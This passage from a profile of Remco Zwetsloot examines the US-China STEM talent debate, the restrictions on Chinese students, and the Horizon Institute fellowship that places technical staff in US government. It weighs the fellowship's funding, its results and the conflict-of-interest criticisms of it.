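| STEM without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering, including social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |

China leads in 2025 on every definition, but "nearly twice as many" is true only of the first. On quality, the researchers noted that about 45 percent of Chinese PhDs came from the country's 42 most elite universities. They had much less evidence on whether employers wanted the graduates' skills.

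The projection can only be partly checked so far. Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S.* gives just over 50,000 Chinese STEM doctorates for 2022, where the CSET series had 55,396. That is up to a tenth lower, but the two series probably count different subjects, since Voronoi's 2022 total is more than double its own 2007 figure but less than double CSET's. For the United States, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training* (2026) reports just under 46,000 science and engineering PhDs in 2024, which is below the path of CSET's broadest series and well above the narrower two. The direction of the forecast looks right, as ITIF's *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) puts average growth since 2000 at about 9 percent a year in China and 3 percent in the United States.

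### The case for keeping Chinese students out

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wanted to bar Chinese students from STEM programmes, arguing, in CSET's summary, that many were returning to China with advanced training in fields such as AI. Others worried more about what students might take while still in the country. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, testified that almost every field office had seen "nontraditional collectors" at universities, including professors, scientists and students. By March 2021, 55 percent of Americans supported limits on Chinese students.

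In *US–China STEM Talent "Decoupling"*, a report for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Zwetsloot (2020) set out the security argument at length. A 2018 Pentagon report warned that Chinese science students "frequently master technologies that later become critical to key military systems". Officials accepted that nearly all of the students came with good intentions, but argued that this did not matter, because Beijing could compel a researcher to collect information, or a student could pass it on without realising. One official said that "no Chinese student who's coming here is untethered from the state".

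Supporters of restrictions also reject the charge of prejudice. The National Association of Scholars' *Opposing Communist Chinese Spies Isn't Racist* argues that China has a record of theft and espionage, and that universities' openness leaves them exposed. ChinaFile's *Can U.S. Find Balance Between Scientific Openness and Security* reports that US intelligence agencies and independent researchers have found that federal research money helped to advance Chinese technologies with military uses.

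Zwetsloot and Arnold replied in *Chinese Students Are Not a Fifth Column*, an April 2021 essay available from CSET. They agreed that the threat was real and cited an estimate by Bill Evanina, a former counterintelligence chief, that perhaps one in a thousand Chinese STEM students and scholars was a bad actor. They gave three reasons why a ban would backfire:

- Students whom the United States turned away could go to Britain, Australia or Japan, where any spies among them would still find advanced research.
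- Almost 90 percent of US research and development takes place outside universities, and within them professors and postdoctoral researchers do most of the leading work.
- China already loses many of its best scientists to the United States, and a ban would send them back or stop them leaving.

The first reason is strong unless allies adopt similar bans, which Zwetsloot and Arnold thought unlikely. The second is weaker than it looks because, although students may be far from sensitive technology while they study, Zwetsloot's own data showed that about 60 percent of AI PhDs went on to work for companies. The third depends on stay rates remaining high.

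### How much leaks, and whether screening can be narrow

Neither side could say how much technology China was gaining through students. Evanina's ratio, applied to the roughly 120,000 Chinese STEM students then in the United States, implies about 120 bad actors. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each could take, which the ratio doesn't measure. Zwetsloot thought researchers generally posed more risk than students, but that the policy debate focused more on students. He also complained that many analysts considered only the costs or only the benefits.

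He favoured narrow measures: refusing visas to people with close ties to the Chinese military, sharing intelligence with allies, using public sources better to track Chinese technology programmes, and building new institutions to help universities protect their research. In May 2020 the Trump administration had introduced a similar rule, barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. A CSET study estimated that the rule might keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, so even a targeted rule can affect far more people than are suspected of spying.

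Narrow screening also requires deciding which technologies to protect, and Zwetsloot's Johns Hopkins report found it unclear which ones the US government had in mind. Screening at the border works best against people who already have suspicious ties. It does little about the case that worried officials most, an honest student whom Beijing later pressures. Zwetsloot argued that a ban would not solve this either, because China could turn to cyber operations or recruit in other countries. That is a good reason not to expect much from a ban, but it does less to show that screening works.

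### Stay rates and visas in 2025 and 2026

Restrictions returned with the second Trump administration. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August Trump said the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students. According to a critical article in Asia Times, Miles Yu, who advised the first Trump administration, wanted the United States to cut academic ties with China sharply and accused China of having "outsourced" its academic system.

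The people Zwetsloot studied have mostly stayed in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin and found that 87 were still at US institutions and 10 had left for China. This supports his view that past stay rates were a good guide to future ones, at least for established researchers. It also counts against his warning that the country would lose its advantage in foreign talent without serious immigration reform, or at least suggests that the loss takes longer than he feared.

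Other signs are less encouraging. An opinion article in The Hill reported that 61 percent of Chinese researchers in the United States had thought about leaving, and that more than 1,400 Chinese scientists left for China in 2021. Thinking about leaving is common and doesn't commit anyone to going, and 1,400 is small compared with the 50,000 Chinese STEM PhDs in the 2017 data. But the Taiwanese example shows why a small number of experienced scientists could still matter.

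The number of foreign students who come may be changing more than the share who stay. A stay rate counts only those who came, so it can remain at 90 percent while the number of people staying falls. In the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) reports that Chinese enrolment at US universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019 and argues that recent restrictions risk hurting the United States more than China. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) modelled a decline in international students and estimated that it would shrink the PhD-level STEM workforce by more than 11 percent and that lost output would reach $240 billion to $481 billion a year after a decade. The figures depend on the decline they assumed, but Zwetsloot described the same mechanism in 2019.

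### The move to CSIS

On 27 October 2021 CSIS announced that Zwetsloot would join its International Security Program to work on the technology workforce, immigration, research security and competition with China. In a paper dated the next day, Zwetsloot (2021) compared the sources of talent in China and the United States. China had awarded 1,886,000 bachelor's degrees in STEM in 2019 and the United States 445,000. But surveys suggested that 60 percent of advanced STEM talent living abroad would consider moving to the United States, and around 10 percent to China. Given the gap in domestic graduates, immigration was the obvious way for the United States to compete.

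Zwetsloot kept working with his former CSET colleagues. The study of long-term stay rates came out in April 2022, while he was at CSIS, and he and Hunt argued in The Hill that the country needed more than the money in two large competition bills. In *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* that February, Hunt (2022) had estimated how many workers new US chip plants would need and how many would have to come from abroad. The problem persisted after both men left CSET. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) warn in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that the plants cannot run at scale without a steady supply of specialised workers. By then Zwetsloot had turned to the shortage of people who understood both technology and policy, which he had encountered when hiring for CSET.

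## The Horizon Institute and technical staff for the US government, from 2022

When Zwetsloot helped CSET recruit in 2019, many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was "really risky" to hire them, and often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical applicants and introduce them to others, but he could send them to very few programmes. That problem led to the creation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

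Zwetsloot's argument for this work is that society cannot rely on companies alone to govern technologies with such wide effects. He thinks government has to take part because its staff serve the public and answer to it, but that it struggles to do so because it lacks talent and independent expertise. He and Dafoe had made a similar point about regulators in 2019.

Few people in the debate over Horizon deny that the government is short of technical experts. They argue mostly about who supplies the experts and who pays them. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. People who distrust regulation may also want better-informed officials, since technical knowledge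 can guard against too much regulation as well as too little.

### From pilot to nonprofit

Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) because it was CSET's main funder. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. After one round, he concluded that policy offices wanted technical staff and that enough good candidates wanted the jobs. The project became a separate nonprofit, which he led with Joan Gass. It spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

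### How the fellowship works

Applicants answer written questions, give references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. Those accepted start with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how the policy world works, who the main players are and how to write for policymakers. For the 2027 cohort, the training runs from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

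In the next stage, matching, fellows decide which congressional offices, agencies or think tanks to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. The host decides whether to make an offer. Fellows work there full time for a year, with the possibility of a second, and can spend one year at a think tank and the other in government. Junior fellows get six months and can go only to think tanks. Horizon pays the salary, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to do, and the host directs the work.

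This arrangement removes most of the risk that Zwetsloot had seen at CSET. The host gets someone who already knows the basics of policy, pays nothing, and has a year to decide whether to keep them. But because the fellow is free, an office's willingness to take one is weak evidence of how much it values the help. A job offer from the office's own budget is better evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee made such an offer to its AI fellow, who had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act.

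Other early fellows worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on biotechnology research in Russia. One helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, which Zwetsloot described as a highlight of the first year.

Base salaries have risen since 2023:

| Level | 2023 | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
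| Senior fellow | – | – | $190,000 or more |

The middle column comes from *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on a website of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the fellowship's pay should not be a reason to turn it down, but should not be so high that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The main rate has since risen by 24 percent. His principle is hardest to follow at the new senior level, which pays $190,000 to people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, because many government jobs pay less than that.

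### Who pays

The plan was for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million. It is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders.

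About 59 percent of the total came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants, and the filings do not name them. The sources of the remaining $12.4 million or so are visible, and 96 percent of it came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of the other supporters that The Chronicle of Philanthropy named, gave $25,000. Horizon may well have the broad base of donors that Zwetsloot wanted, but outsiders cannot confirm it from these records.

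### Results and newer programmes

Horizon reports that it had placed more than 150 people by the end of 2025. Its January 2026 job advert on Mediabistro gives a figure of more than 100 for the fellowship alone, so the rest presumably came through its other services, such as career advice and headhunting. The 2025 cohort of 27 fellows was the largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon claims a matching rate of nearly 100 percent for the fellowship and says that over 90 percent of alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government.

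The last figure is impressive, but "policy and government" includes think tanks, so it does not show how many alumni joined the government. Nor does it show how many would have found such jobs without the fellowship. Applicants already want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the strongest of them. If six in ten would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship accounts for about three in ten, not nine. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, though the fellows have reason to be grateful to Horizon. In the same evaluation, written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

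It is even harder to tell how these jobs affect policy. A fellow may improve a bill, make it worse, or spend the year answering letters, and all three count equally as placements. Zwetsloot has said that he expects many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", and to come from having enough people around who can answer a policymaker's questions about technology. He may be right, but such benefits are difficult to evaluate.

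He has also said that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have this capacity permanently and in-house. Horizon has since added programmes of its own. The AI Policy Career Accelerator, which runs online from September to May, is for people whom the fellowship does not suit. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) lists as examples final-year undergraduates looking for a first job and mid-career professionals who need money for a 3-to-12-month transition. Another fellowship supports the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science.

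In mid-2026 Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. The White House had just issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the two documents spread the work across agencies, some of them poorly prepared. The Treasury, which had barely been involved in AI policy six months earlier, was to lead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The government's main civilian cyber defence agency received new duties after losing about a third of its staff in a year.

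Horizon recruits for such jobs, so it has an interest in describing the need as urgent, but the staff losses are a concrete sign that the need exists. The government is also recruiting technologists itself. Its Tech Force programme, launched in 2025, brings them in for limited terms, and the memorandum ordered a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. Neither yet provides the permanent in-house staff Zwetsloot wants.

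### The conflict-of-interest charge

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which called Horizon a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". Horizon fellows were then working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain licences for advanced AI. Politico described the fellows as part of a larger network of Open Philanthropy grantees, including CSET and the RAND Corporation, that was pushing Washington to focus on the threats future AI might pose to human survival.

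Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared this focus would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

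Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He described the placement of Horizon's fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared independent.

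Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he has little to gain personally from rules that favour the company. But Stretton's objection also covers policy interests, which the promise does not address, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

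Zwetsloot replied that he had run the project independently from the start, that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, pay for technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

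"Effectively created" fairly describes the money and the legal shelter, but it overstates the case if it means that Open Philanthropy ran the programme. Levine said the funder took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. The evidence on selection is more awkward for Horizon. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's website by the time of the report.

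Even without screening, the applicants may tend to share similar views. Most early fellows came from AI and biotechnology, two fields that also mattered to Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism listing puts the fellowship under "global catastrophic risks". But public universities such as Binghamton and Rutgers also advertise it to their students.

Politico showed that Horizon's fellows held influential positions but reported much less about what they did there. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. Senators' offices have an obvious reason to play down the influence of staff whom someone else pays. Open Philanthropy's website had said that fellows would be "drafting legislation".

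Zwetsloot, who had briefly worked at OpenAI himself, also faced questions about fellows who came from AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow, for example, had moved to the Senate straight from OpenAI. Zwetsloot replied that such people do not necessarily support their old employers, and that some are quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

Criticism from the right followed in autumn 2025. The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that two fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

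This is weak evidence of Horizon's influence, because many national security conservatives want export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Horizon also does not look partisan, since by the newspaper's count it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

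### The opposite complaint

That range of views bothers some people who fear human extinction from AI. Mikhail Samin, a past donor to Horizon, complained in *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* that many people in his circles had not yet realised that Horizon's people did not share this fear. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He later added that some readers had told him of different experiences with a minority of Horizon's people. One commenter claimed that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce the risk.

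Michael Dickens had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, he listed Horizon among the groups he would not fund and estimated a 55 percent chance that it was making the world worse. That estimate is close to even, so it reflects uncertainty more than a finding.

The evidence behind the complaint is also weak. When a reader asked Samin what he based it on, he cited conversations with Horizon's people and with others who knew them. Another commenter had, a couple of years earlier, met one fellow who did not care about the risk. Someone else thought Horizon deliberately mixed people who worry about extinction with people who want technology policy to go well in general, and considered both aims laudable.

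Horizon does not claim to select for this worry, and Zwetsloot told Politico that it didn't. Samin's complaint, if accurate, therefore supports his defence against the first set of critics. It doesn't clear him of Stretton's charge, because a funder can have an interest in a bill whatever the fellow working on it believes.

The two complaints contradict each other only on what fellows think, which an anonymous survey could largely settle. A commenter on Samin's post suggested better questions than whether someone cares about existential risk, which is easy to affirm. One was what a fellow would work on if a senator let them choose any topic in technology policy. Asking applicants that question before selection, and fellows again after their placement, would show whether Horizon picks people with particular priorities or changes their priorities.

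Influence on policy is harder to measure. Most fellows get more than one offer, so every year some offices try to get a fellow and fail. Researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearings of those offices with those of similar offices that got one. With only about 15 congressional offices as hosts by autumn 2025, only a large difference would be visible. Fellows' drafts and memos would reveal more, though few offices would release them. As for independence, the obvious step is for Horizon to name the people behind its donor-advised money, or at least to publish the share that comes from its largest donor.

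### Zwetsloot's own role

Public sources show no US government post held by Zwetsloot, who is connected to the government through the people Horizon places there. A September 2025 profile on The Org lists him as Horizon's co-founder and executive director and as an adjunct fellow at CSIS. No later source confirms that he still held either position in late 2026.
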